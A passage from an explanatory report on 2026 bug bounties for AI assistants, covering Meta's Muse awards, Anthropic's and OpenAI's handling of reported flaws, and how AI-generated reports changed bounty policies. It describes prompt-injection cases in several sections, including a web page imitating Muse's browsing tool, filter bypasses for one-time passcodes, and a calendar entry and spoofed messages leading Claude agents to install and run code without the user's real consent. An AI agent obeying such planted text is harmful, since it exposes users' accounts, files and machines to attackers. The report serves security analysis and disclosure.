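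The check, like Tymshare's compiler, was presumably adequate until somebody changed the system around it. The language model played no part in the attack, which could have worked against any web service with the same arrangement of proxies.

The researcher found the flaw about four months before the launch. Meta shut the service down, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting requests just because they were local. It did not disclose how many machines the flaw had exposed, what the tokens gave access to or whether it had revoked them. No evidence suggests that members of the public lost anything, but Meta says on its bounty site that it bases payment on the greatest impact its own staff can find, not only on what the researcher demonstrated. The bounty probably reflects what the same mistake could have exposed once millions of people had connected their email.

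Meta has paid less for conventional flaws elsewhere in its systems. The security firm AppSecure found that Meta AI, the company's chatbot, did not check who owned a stored record, so an attacker could obtain other users' prompts and generated images. Meta paid $10,000 for the finding, according to AppSecure's *Bug Bounty Research*. It put a temporary fix in place within a month of the December 2024 report and a full fix the following April. Ben Sadeghipour received $100,000 for a flaw that let him run commands on an internal Facebook server, according to TechRadar's *Researcher nets major reward for finding Facebook bug*. In 2026 Rony K. Roy received $78,000 for reporting a series of missing checks in Meta's customer support systems. By his account in IBTimes UK's *Ethical Hacker Finds Meta Security Flaw That Could Reveal Support Records*, an attacker could have read private conversations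 and any uploaded files, and altered support cases.

The Meta AI flaw and the Muse flaw both exposed what people had said to an assistant, but one award was thirty times the other. The most likely reason is that the flaw with the larger award also exposed an agent's access tokens, which an attacker may be able to use to enter accounts at other companies. Meta's general increase in payments since 2024 is too small to account for the difference.

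### Text that Muse read

Two of the five awards were $90,000 each. In one attack, a malicious web page imitated the messages that Muse's browsing tool sends to the language model. The model treated the attacker's words as the tool's and carried out actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked.

Meta says that its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. These variations are not a random sample of what attackers will try, and someone starting from a different idea may succeed much more often. Even with a random sample, catching all 100 would show with 95% confidence only that the classifiers miss no more than about 3% of attacks. eWEEK pointed out that Meta gave no false-positive rate and no independent validation. Without a false-positive rate, the result is hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked every web page would also catch all 100. Under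 Meta's rules, a later report showing that a flaw Meta has already assessed is still there could earn a second payment, so a researcher with a variation that works may have a claim.

The other $90,000 was for using specially formatted text to get past the filters Muse uses to redact one-time passcodes from email. Many services email these codes to confirm a login or a change of password. An attacker who controlled an agent with access to the victim's mailbox could request a new password for one of the victim's accounts and have the agent pass on the code.

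In May 2026 Meta listed a maximum of $20,000 for bypassing two-factor authentication, which often depends on the same sort of code. The Muse award was four and a half times that. A mailbox receives codes from many companies, so an agent that can read them puts many accounts at risk. If the researcher demonstrated only the bypass, Meta also paid generously for the failure of a single safeguard. Chrome would probably have paid nothing, because its rules don't count a failure to remove hidden text as a flaw.

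### The Android app and the Mac updater

Meta paid $50,000 for a flaw in Muse's Android app and $1,000 for one in its Mac app. Both attacks start on the victim's device, but they differ in what the attacker already has and what the attacker gains.

The Android attacker starts with a malicious app on the phone, which has very little access because of Android's sandbox. The flaw let this app load a page of the attacker's choosing into one of Muse's web views (browser windows inside an app). The web view had special privileges, and the page could potentially obtain its credentials. If those credentials gave access to the user's Muse account, the attacker could then reach the virtual machine in Meta's cloud and the services connected to it, and would no longer need the phone.

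The Mac attacker already has access to the computer and can abuse Muse's automatic updates to run code with the app's privileges. Such an attacker can probably do a good deal of harm without Muse. The bug adds only what macOS allows Muse and denies to other programs, which depends on the permissions the user has granted. It adds almost nothing if Muse has no special permissions, but it may expose the user's mail and messages if Muse has Full Disk Access. Meta had to set one bounty for both cases, and it chose twice its minimum.

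The Android award is over five times the $9,000 that Google's March 2025 rules allowed for a malicious app stealing data from a main Android app. The Mac award equals Apple's reward for obtaining data protected by TCC without fully bypassing it. Apple and the maker that paid the Mac award therefore set the same low price for a similar result, although this could be a coincidence, since both amounts are round numbers.

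Malware on a Mac could also have redirected Muse's audio recordings to an outside server and compromised access to the user's account. An independent analyst published this flaw on X, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta said the risk was low and that it had released a fix. Meta's view of the risk is easier to accept for the recordings than for the account. If the malware could take over a Muse account, it would gain much the same thing as the malicious Android app, and the $50,000 award suggests that Meta took that seriously.

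### The flaw that Meta downgraded

In September 2026 an outside researcher used the bounty programme to report a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. The Information obtained Meta's internal incident report, which first classified the flaw as SEV-2. Asianet Newsable describes this as Meta's second-highest severity rating. *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes it as the third-highest of five, which would fit a scale that starts at zero. Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3, and a spokesperson said the first classification had been a mistake.

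The attack worked only if the victim asked Muse to summarise or otherwise process a link to a compromised page, then selected "allow" when Muse displayed a prompt with a security notice. The first condition is easy to meet because people often use assistants to summarise links. The second is harder to meet, though users who see many such prompts may approve them out of habit.

Meta's other rules pay less when an attack needs this kind of step. For flaws that let an attacker run code in its mobile apps, Meta's *Mobile remote code execution* bases the payment on the number of "clicks", meaning actions by the victim. Opening a message thread counts as one. In 2022 Meta offered $130,000 for taking over an account with no clicks and $50,000 with one click, according to Dark Reading's *Meta Ponies Up $300K Bounty for Zero-Click Mobile RCE Bugs in Facebook*. One action by the victim thus reduced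 the reward by about 60%, and the Muse attack needed two such actions.

Meta responded by making the warning clearer and more prominent, which is slightly at odds with the lower rating. The user's consent was a good reason to rate the flaw as less serious only if the warning already gave users enough information to refuse, in which case there was less need to change it. Meta may have reasoned that the warning was adequate but still worth improving. Neither news report gives the researcher's reward, so it is unclear whether the lower rating reduced it.

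### Google and Microsoft

Google reportedly paid $430,000 for flaws in its AI products between 2023 and October 2025, when it opened a separate programme for them. Meta's largest Muse award is 70% of that total. Lower rewards explain part of the gap, since Google's abuse programme, which handled many of those reports, offered at most $13,337 per report in March 2025. The Google products covered could also do much less for their users than Muse, especially in the early years, so an injected instruction could cause harm in fewer ways.

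Microsoft's closest equivalent is Zero Day Quest, a contest that concentrated on Copilot and cloud services. Microsoft (2025) calls it the largest live hacking competition of its kind. It attracted more than 600 submissions, about as many as Muse, and paid more than $1.6 million across its qualifying round and live event, or about $2,700 per submission, against $1,900 for Muse. The contest offered extra money on top of the ordinary bounties. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) lists potential awards of up to $4 million, so researchers claimed about 40% of what they could have won. The published total combines Copilot with cloud services, so flaws such as an injection that makes Copilot leak a file could account for most of the money or very little.

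Microsoft paid about $17 million across all its programmes in the year covered by its August 2025 review. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft's largest single reward in the following year, to June 2026, was $200,000. That is two-thirds of Meta's largest reward for Muse.

In the older Bugcrowd data, 18.5% of submissions to paying programmes earned money, nearly twice the share for Muse, even with Muse's private phase included.

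### Flaws that earned no bounty

The payments don't cover flaws that Meta's own engineers found, including the virtual machine escapes they hurried to repair before the launch (Koebler, 2026, *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*). An internal message mentioned a "sudden surge" in reports of such escapes, and teams worked nights and weekends to repair them, according to UNN. At least one of the flaws was connected to an exploit discovered in Linux's virtualisation code in July. Isolation between users occupied several of Meta's security teams and reached Mark Zuckerberg, but it might look like a minor worry from the five awards that Meta described, since none was for an escape.

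Outside researchers' work can also be missing from the record of awards. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes a chain of flaws that the security firm NebuSec reported to Meta, but mentions no award. Muse uses the Chromium browser to produce PDFs, and the researchers could run code in the agent's isolated environment by getting Muse to export a malicious web page. A weakness in the Sentinel then let them extract the user's conversations and stored memories. They could also alter those memories. They used Linux kernel exploits, developed with an automated tool, to escape the isolated environment, gain full control of the user's virtual machine and reach the login credentials that Meta keeps from the agent.

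NebuSec did not show a way to reach other users' machines, there was no evidence of real attacks, and Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published. Still, the chain started from a web page and defeated two of the protections that Muse's design relies on most. It is also hard to place in one of Meta's reward categories, because it begins like a prompt injection, with text from a stranger, but relies mostly on ordinary flaws in a browser and a kernel. If Meta filed it under code execution, a count of "prompt injection" awards would exclude it.

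Some failures have no attacker and so produce no bounty report. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. One employee had received bank balances that were not his. Another had been reminded to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she did not remember letting Muse read. A colleague found that Muse had permission to see push notifications by default on Android. *Not a-Muse-d!*, the version of the story in The Straits Times, quotes a Meta spokesperson who called these isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or text the model had made up. If even one was a real leak between accounts, it could have been among the most valuable flaws in the programme for anyone able to reproduce it, but an employee who posts a complaint in a feedback group has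 no reason to find out whether the leak was real.

Meta also chose which awards to describe. The five average $106,200, more than nine times the average of the rest, so they are clearly not a random sample. Meta may have picked them because they were instructive, because it had fixed the flaws or because large awards attract researchers. Of the $531,000 total for the five, 56% went to the server flaw, 34% to the two attacks that used text and 10% to the two on the user's device. Those proportions could be very different across all 64 findings.

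Even a complete list of paid reports would partly reflect Meta's bounty amounts, which draw researchers towards injections and away from the Mac app. It would also partly reflect how difficult each target is. Meta describes WhatsApp's apps and servers as "high targets" that are also among the hardest places to find flaws, and it built a research tool for them after researchers asked for help. This suggests that a shortage of reports doesn't mean attackers have lost interest.

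## How AI-assisted reports changed rewards and access in 2026

The number of bug reports, whether low or high, is weak evidence about attackers. In 2026, language models made it much easier to find real flaws and to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Checking a report still took staff time. Google cut many of its Chrome rewards, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once, and curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports. The increase in reports could explain all three changes even if nobody's view of attackers had changed.

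### Cheap reports and expensive checks

In the earlier example, a search that cost $1,500 was worthwhile only for a reward of at least $75,000, because the researcher had a 10% chance of finding a flaw and a 20% chance of having it accepted. Suppose an AI tool cuts the cost to $300 and raises the chance of finding a flaw to 50%, while the chance of acceptance stays the same. The smallest worthwhile reward is then $3,000, so the maker could offer 96% less and still receive the report.

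The maker also pays to check reports. If each check costs t and a share v of reports is valid, the maker spends t / v on checks for each valid report. At a hypothetical $200 per check, that is about $1,300 when 15% of reports are valid and $4,000 when 5% are. Lower rewards reduce this cost only if they deter people who send bad reports. The maker can also demand better proof, automate the checks or restrict who may submit, but a list of rewards doesn't show these changes.

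Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, temporarily stopped accepting new reports.

Attackers can also use AI tools to find flaws. As these tools make flaws easier to find, attacks become more likely, yet rewards may fall.

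### curl's share of valid reports

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports the project received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). TechSpot reports that the share was above 15% before the surge in reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, as Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes. But he found debunking the bad ones exhausting, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) he announced that payments would stop at the end of January.

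The share of valid reports then recovered. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities and that invalid AI reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report still showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, at most five of them valid, it was now getting about 200, about 30 of them valid. Valid reports had thus risen at least sixfold. Reports without a vulnerability had also risen, from about 95 to 170, though more of these described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

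The end of payments probably explains only part of the improvement. Stenberg informally asked other open-source maintainers whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they did. Better tools are more likely than curl's decision to explain a trend across so many projects. The rise in volume also shows that some of these searches now cost very little, since without a reward people will look for a flaw only if the search costs almost nothing or brings some other benefit, such as reputation.

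Good reports were also a burden. In *Daniel's week* (June 2026), Stenberg apologised to curl's developers because security reports had kept him from reviewing their other work. The project then accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as he had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

### Google's revision of spring 2026

Google revised its Android and Chrome programmes in late April 2026. It raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. That reward is for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone's Titan M security chip without any action by the user and survives a restart. The reward for the same attack without surviving a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the reward for stealing data from the phone's secure element rose from $250,000 to $375,000. All three rose by exactly 50%, which suggests that Google applied a general increase rather than estimating the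 danger of each attack separately.

Google cut Chrome's standard rewards. The base reward is now $500 for a memory flaw, which is an error in how a program handles memory that may let an attacker read data or run code. Google multiplies this amount according to how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards were a tenth of what they had been. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, Google also began phasing out bonuses, introduced a year earlier, for attacks that read and write memory freely or run code. A complete chain of flaws that takes over the browser can still earn $250,000.

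Google said that AI had made long reports effortless to write, and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. It therefore wanted short reports containing little more than a working reproduction. For Android, however, it strongly encouraged researchers to propose a patch. In both cases, Google was paying for work that was still hard to do with its own staff and tools.

Google also narrowed the scope for flaws in the Linux kernel, on which Android is built. It now concentrates on the parts of the kernel it maintains, and accepts flaws elsewhere only with concrete proof that someone could exploit them on Android or on Google's devices. A researcher who uses an AI tool to find a suspicious line of code in those other parts must now do the harder work of proving it can be exploited before Google will consider it. Attackers can still use the excluded flaws if they do the same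 work.

Google expected to pay more in total bounties in 2026 than in 2025. It paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, or about $22,900 each, according to TechRadar. If the average payment per report halved, Google would have to pay for more than twice as many reports to exceed that total. TechSpot's figures for Chrome make that plausible, since two versions released in the summer of 2026 fixed over 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

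Some evidence suggests that the changes in rewards reflect changes in threats. Google also said that it was focusing on the flaws with the greatest effect on users, which certainly include those that let an attacker take over a phone's security chip. But Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* describes the programme as targeting kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect, which concerns the supply of reports rather than the threat. The danger from Chrome's memory flaws is also very unlikely to have fallen by nine-tenths in the same spring that AI made them easier to find.

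### Apple's cap and the Bynario report

Since June 2026, Apple has limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once. A researcher who reaches the limit has to wait 30 days or request a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple has not disclosed the size of the limit.

The policy became widely known in August, when the Financial Times reported what had happened to Bynario, a seven-person Italian security start-up. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, including a privilege escalation exploit that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated that this exploit would fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market, according to Entrepreneur's *Apple Is So Overwhelmed With AI-Generated Bug Reports*. No buyer has confirmed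 his estimate.

The accounts differ on how many reports got through. 9to5Mac writes that Bynario reported eight flaws in 2025 and five in 2026 before Apple blocked further submissions. TechSpot writes that Bynario tried to report five of its new findings, but the quota initially blocked them. If the limit was five and Bynario could file five more after each 30-day wait, reporting 50 flaws would have taken nine waits, or about nine months.

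Apple limits open reports because, it says, bad reports delay good ones. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Apple told the Financial Times its reviewers were getting large numbers of poor submissions from amateurs using AI, some about flaws that did not exist. Apple also said that researchers can "easily request an increase" at any time. The limit treats everyone alike, and researchers with urgent cases can ask for a higher one. But it works badly for a team whose tools find many real flaws at once, because Apple has to decide whether to raise the team's quota before seeing the reports that would justify the increase.

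Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings after enquiries from the Financial Times. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026), TechSpot and TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* all identify the blocked exploit as CVE-2026-43760, a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing. But Apple had fixed that flaw on 27 July, about a week before the Financial Times described the review as under way. Either the newspaper's account was out of date or the blocked exploit was a different one.

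The Screen Sharing flaw is an example of a confused deputy. Someone connecting to a Mac remotely can log in with a macOS account or, if the owner allows it, with an older kind of password that isn't tied to any account. The programs that copy files use the account's permissions after an account login, but Fitzl explains in *Inside the screensharingd bugs* that they kept the powers of root, the account that can do almost anything, when someone logged in with the older password. Someone who knew only that password could therefore make the Mac read protected files or create new ones as root. Bynario showed that this was enough to run commands as root.

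On 6 August Apple released an emergency update for another Screen Sharing flaw, which let an attacker on the network log in without valid credentials, and again credited Pesoli. By 12 August the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was reporting that intruders had gained root access to Macs exposed to the internet and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Fitzl does not connect the cap with this flaw, so the cap should not be blamed for the attacks, but they do show how quickly attackers can use a flaw of the kind Bynario was finding. In *No Country for Old Passwords*, the security firm Calif describes how it compared the Mac software before and after the update and had a working exploit in about four hours.

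Established researchers have other ways to reach Apple. In May, Calif handed Apple a printed report of a kernel exploit at a meeting at Apple's headquarters, so that it would not get lost among the many other submissions. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and the summer, according to *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. GitHub explicitly favored researchers with good records by using their past work to set their initial access to its bounty program. Such a policy keeps out many bad reports, but it also keeps out the occasional strong newcomer, and a few newcomers were unusually productive after Google raised its rewards in 2024.

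### Permission bypasses and memory flaws

Flaws that let another app borrow an assistant app's permissions are usually logic flaws rather than memory flaws. In the first example, the game gets the user's messages because the assistant doesn't check which app sent the request, and no program crashes. Apple's limits seem likely to discourage reports of logic flaws more than reports of memory flaws.

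Apple pays $1,000 for obtaining data protected by TCC without a full bypass, and far more for attacks on the kernel. If a limit allows only five open reports, a researcher with fifty findings would sensibly leave the $1,000 ones until last. Without such a limit, cheaper AI-assisted searches could have made up for Apple's reward cut. A $1,500 search can't pay for itself with a $1,000 reward, but a $300 search can if the chance of finding a flaw and having Apple accept it exceeds 30%. However, AI tools also led to the limit on open reports, which undoes much of this benefit.

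Attacks that use an AI assistant's permission are also harder to prove. Apple may permanently remove a researcher who has had more than two 180-day pauses for ineligible reports. During a pause, it still processes reports that capture a Target Flag or demonstrate the problem in a fully packaged virtual copy of iOS or macOS. A kernel attack can often capture a flag, but an attack through an assistant's permission generally can't, because it leaves the TCC database unchanged. The researcher could package a virtual Mac with the assistant installed, but the assistant may need a live account and a model on its maker's servers, and the model may behave differently by the time Apple tests the attack.

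Google's spring revision, which cut rewards for memory flaws in Chrome and excluded many flaws in the Linux kernel, is good evidence for the opposite view. Permission bypasses can also be easier to check. A reviewer can run a short script to see whether it opens a file it should not be able to open, while judging whether a memory flaw is dangerous may take days of expert work. MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026) reports that Calif used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for its kernel exploit but still needed its own expertise. Apple has a particular reason to want reports of logic flaws, because its newest chips have a protection designed to stop memory attacks, and Bynario's exploit did not trigger it.

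Google's lower rewards therefore affect memory flaws more, while Apple's limits on access probably affect permission bypasses more, at least when the bypass pays little and yields no flag. Apple could easily correct this by not counting reports that include a working script. Until it does, a fall in reports of permission bypasses would be poor evidence that macOS had fewer of them.

### Outside finders and prompt injection

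Apple now searches its own code with AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its summer updates contained five times as many fixes as usual, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The Decoder asked whether large companies might eventually find their flaws themselves, and there is a serious argument that they could for prompt injection. An assistant's maker can have a model write thousands of malicious emails every night and test them on versions that no outsider has seen. If the maker plants a secret in a test mailbox, a program can check whether it leaks, without a reviewer. Outsiders have less information, and many of their reports will be reworded attacks on a weakness the maker already knows about. Prompt injection reports also take more work to check than most other bug reports, since a reviewer may need to connect several accounts and repeat the attack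 ten times.

However, source code at least provides a definite place to look. An injection may depend on a web page, an extension from one company and a permission from another, and the assistant's maker can test only the combinations it thinks of. Makers miss flaws even when they have the source code. When Apple repaired Screen Sharing in July, it left a second way past the login in the same source file. It also removed a more dangerous flaw that the researcher Pedro Vilaça had found and never reported. Vilaça believes Apple did this by accident, while fixing something it had described as a way to crash the service. A company that misses a flaw in the same file it is repairing will surely miss some attacks that pass through other companies' products.

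Makers' spending also suggests that they still want outside researchers. According to Google (2026), the company received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report, at an April 2025 event in Tokyo devoted to its AI products. It reportedly paid $430,000 for AI flaws over the whole period from 2023 to October 2025, so either this one event accounts for almost all of that money or the total leaves out live events. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, and Meta was paying large sums for attacks on Muse that autumn, long after the surge in reports had begun.

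The stronger argument is for using outside finders, but for a narrower job than before. When a researcher showed that a web page could imitate the messages from Muse's browsing tool, Meta paid $90,000 and then ran its own tests of 100 variations of the attack. Outsiders were useful for finding the new idea, since a machine could produce the variations. If other makers divide the work this way, they will pay well for a new route into an assistant and little or nothing for rewordings that use the same route, even if many attackers try them.

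## Reports that makers rejected or disputed

Bounty rules leave many reports to the company's judgement, and its answers to researchers show how it applies its threat model to real attacks. But a company can also close a report for reasons unrelated to its threat model. In 2026, for example, Apple and Anthropic told several researchers that someone else had already found the flaw they reported.

### ChatGPT for Mac

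On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a program already on the computer act through the app. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which works on macOS security, had found the flaw. He needed only about a dozen lines of code to read the app's stored conversations and make ChatGPT carry out commands, such as opening the browser, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

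The app consists of several components that check each other's digital signatures, so that only OpenAI's own code can direct them. One component was a script interpreter, which had OpenAI's signature but would run instructions from anyone. The app could therefore identify the program calling it, but not who was directing that program. The same gap makes assistants useful to attackers on macOS. The app also checked which processes had started the caller, but Wardle found an easy way to pass that check too.

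Antipov (2026) points out in *В ChatGPT для macOS нашли способ выполнять код внутри доверенного процесса* that the attacker first had to run code on the victim's Mac, though that code needed no special rights. The flaw therefore did not let anyone break into a Mac remotely. The attacker's gains depended on what the user had allowed ChatGPT to do. According to Loupia (2026) in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions*, this could include using the victim's browser sessions.

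OpenAI listed the flaw in its public security log as CVE-2026-100754. A spokesman told WIRED that the company was improving its security practices but needed to move faster. None of these accounts mentions a payment or a known victim, or reports OpenAI arguing that it wasn't responsible for the flaw because of malware on the Mac.

OpenAI had responded in much the same way to a simpler flaw in 2024. Pereira Vieito discovered that the app stored conversations in plain text, where any other program on the Mac could read them, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT for Mac app logged queries in an unencrypted file*. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Blake's *ChatGPT’s free macOS app had a big, worrying security hole*, that it had released a version that encrypted them. Encryption mainly protects the files from someone who can already read the user's disk, so OpenAI was in effect treating local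 programs as a threat. The 2026 flaw offered a way around that protection, since the app can presumably decrypt its own files.

Wardle also reported a similar flaw in the dictation feature of Meta's Muse, which could expose an authentication token. Meta has repaired it. In early October, OpenAI was still reviewing his report about the link between ChatGPT and Dots, its always-on assistant. If one person can find several such flaws within months, they are probably common. That would give a company a reason to pay little for each one, even if it expected attackers to use them. Meta paid only $1,000 for a flaw in Muse's Mac updater.

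### Claude Dispatch

Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's agent for computers. Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from anyone signed in to the Claude website, although the site showed no link to it. A browser extension that could run scripts on the site could therefore instruct Claude Desktop as if it were the user.

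The attack required the victim to be signed in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch on and the computer awake. The attack could also use a legitimate extension with a security flaw or a compromised update, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes a test in which a script asked Claude to install a software package. Claude did not proceed at first because the package was unfamiliar, but it did after the script sent reassurance in the user's name. Claude also asked for approval, but the approval buttons were in the web page that the extension controlled, so the script could press them. The package then opened the Calculator app, a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. A real attacker could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within the limits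 of Claude's permissions.

Weizman ran the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. He argues that an extension on someone's home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but he did not demonstrate this. Forever Security reported no real attacks, but it found the setup he describes, personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on, at some of its customers' workplaces.

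Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. By its account, Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May but closed it as a duplicate of a flaw its own staff had found. On 13 October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, some existing users could still keep using the feature "for now", according to the help page, and the researchers said the attack still worked. None of the accounts mentions a payment, and the report presumably earned nothing because it was a duplicate.

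Lyons writes in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that Anthropic had taken no action since May to fix the flaw. That may be true of the code, but the help page described Dispatch as closed to new users, which limits the number of people at risk, whatever Anthropic's reason.

By accepting the report, Anthropic agreed that its threat model includes a hostile browser extension that runs commands through Claude Desktop. The reason for the delay of almost six months is less clear. Anthropic may have thought attacks were unlikely, or it may have decided that a feature it planned to remove was not worth repairing. Weizman suggests that the problem may instead lie in the design. He says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, though his article includes no test of either. If he is right, a proper repair would require changes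 to several products, and Anthropic could have taken the danger seriously despite the long delay.

### "We already knew"

Anthropic gave the same answer to two other teams that spring. On 27 April, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read and operate web pages. The extension obeyed any script running on the Claude website without checking who had put it there. According to Shrivastava in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, another extension with few or no permissions could therefore use Claude to share files from Google Drive, send email or copy private code from GitHub. Anthropic replied that it had already identified the issue and would fix it in a later update. LayerX says the eventual fix was partial and left the underlying cause in place.

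Manifold Security filed two more reports about the same extension through Anthropic's bounty programme on 21 May, as TechRadar reported. In the first, another extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine preset tasks. In the second, it could put Claude's side panel into a mode that skips the normal permission checks. Anthropic closed both reports. According to Techlicious' *A Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extensions read your Gmail*, Anthropic said that an internal report already covered the fake click and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the privileged mode. Both attacks still worked in the 7 July version, after eight releases.

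In less than a month, three teams sent Anthropic flaws that it said it had already found. All of these attacks depend on the trust that Anthropic's software places in its own website, and a company that had noticed this general weakness could fairly regard each new example as a duplicate. But researchers can't check whether Anthropic had noticed it. They see a closed report and a flaw that still works, so it makes sense for them to look for something else. Anthropic would then hear less about an attack that remained possible.

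Anthropic accepted that the internal report described a real flaw, but in its answer about the privileged mode, it denied that an attacker could reach the mode at all. A working demonstration could refute that denial, and the researchers say they have one.

Apple also treated a report from Mysk as a duplicate. Mysk had found CVE-2026-28910, a flaw in macOS's Archive Utility that let a program replace the code of other apps and read files the user had refused to share. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the researchers' account. They reported the flaw in October 2025 and had long discussions with Apple, and it seemed clear to them that Apple had not seen it before. Apple fixed the flaw in March 2026, told them their report was a duplicate, and later confirmed that it would pay nothing.

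Mysk asked how likely it was that two people would independently report a flaw that had been in every previous version of macOS. This is probably more likely than it sounds, because valid duplicates were common on Bugcrowd even before AI tools made searching much easier. Mysk also doubted that Apple would have known about a critical flaw before October and left it unpatched until March. But Apple took five months to fix the flaw after Mysk's report, so an earlier report could easily have waited another month or two. The length of the discussions is better evidence for Mysk, although the people who handled its report may not have known about an earlier one. Apple could settle the question by giving the date of the first report.

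Apple's refusal to pay may have cost Mysk a fair amount, because Mysk reported the flaw a month before Apple cut its reward for a full TCC bypass, though it is unclear whether the flaw would have counted as one. Apple fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE number, so the refusal is not evidence that it considered the attack unimportant. Apple also lost a source of reports, since Mysk said it would stop submitting flaws through the programme.

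Other people quoted by Tsai have similar complaints about Apple, though researchers whom Apple paid promptly have less reason to post about it. Two commenters describe reports that Apple dismissed and later acted on. One found in January 2024 that a script could still get the addresses of private Safari windows after the user had locked them. Apple could not identify a security issue, but by macOS 15.7.8 the script no longer worked. The other could not reset an app's Full Disk Access after upgrading macOS, and says that Apple dismissed the report but fixed the bug in 2026. If these accounts are accurate, Apple's rejection of a report doesn't mean that macOS will always allow the behavior it describes.

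### An attack that works "by design"

In February 2026, LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop that used a calendar entry containing instructions to download and run code. If the user asked Claude to check their calendar and "take care of it", Claude followed the instructions through an extension that can run commands, without asking for confirmation. The attacker could gain full control of the computer without already having a program on it. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity rating of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions with over 10,000 active users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

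Anthropic declined to fix it. The Decoder describes this as a decision "by design" and an example of the conflict between security and usefulness in agents. Many users want an assistant that can read a calendar with one extension and act with another, and any barrier between the two would also block legitimate tasks.

By contrast, Anthropic fully fixed its official extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes in version 0.1.9 after a report from Koi Security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. The extensions had inserted text into system commands without first making it safe.

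The attacker's starting point and the harm were nearly the same in both cases. The flaw that Anthropic left alone had the higher severity rating (10 against 8.9), although the finders assigned the ratings. If Anthropic's decisions depended mainly on which attacks it expected, it should have treated the two reports alike. The more obvious difference is that Koi found a programming mistake with a known fix, while LayerX found a consequence of letting a language model combine tools. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers used crafted content to get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in an attack that relied on how the app isolated pop-up windows, so OpenAI also had something specific to fix.

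Anthropic's decision can reasonably be defended. The user had installed an extension that could run commands, and a bounty for every text that triggered it would mean paying repeatedly for one known weakness. Google takes a similar position on hidden text in Chrome, but it pays when such text leads to a harmful action that the user did not confirm, and running a stranger's code would surely be one. Anthropic could have let Claude keep combining extensions but required the user to confirm before it ran downloaded code. Some users would approve without reading, but others would notice that a question about their appointments had led to a software installation.

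### Is a device with malware on it already lost?

Several of these attacks begin with hostile software on the victim's computer. Some security engineers argue that an app's maker can do nothing to help at that point. A malicious program can read the user's files, record what they type and perhaps alter the app itself, so fixing one flaw would only make the attacker switch to another method. It would also take time away from fixing flaws that let attackers in. Chrome's published threat model follows this reasoning, as did Valve in a 2019 dispute over its Steam games client.

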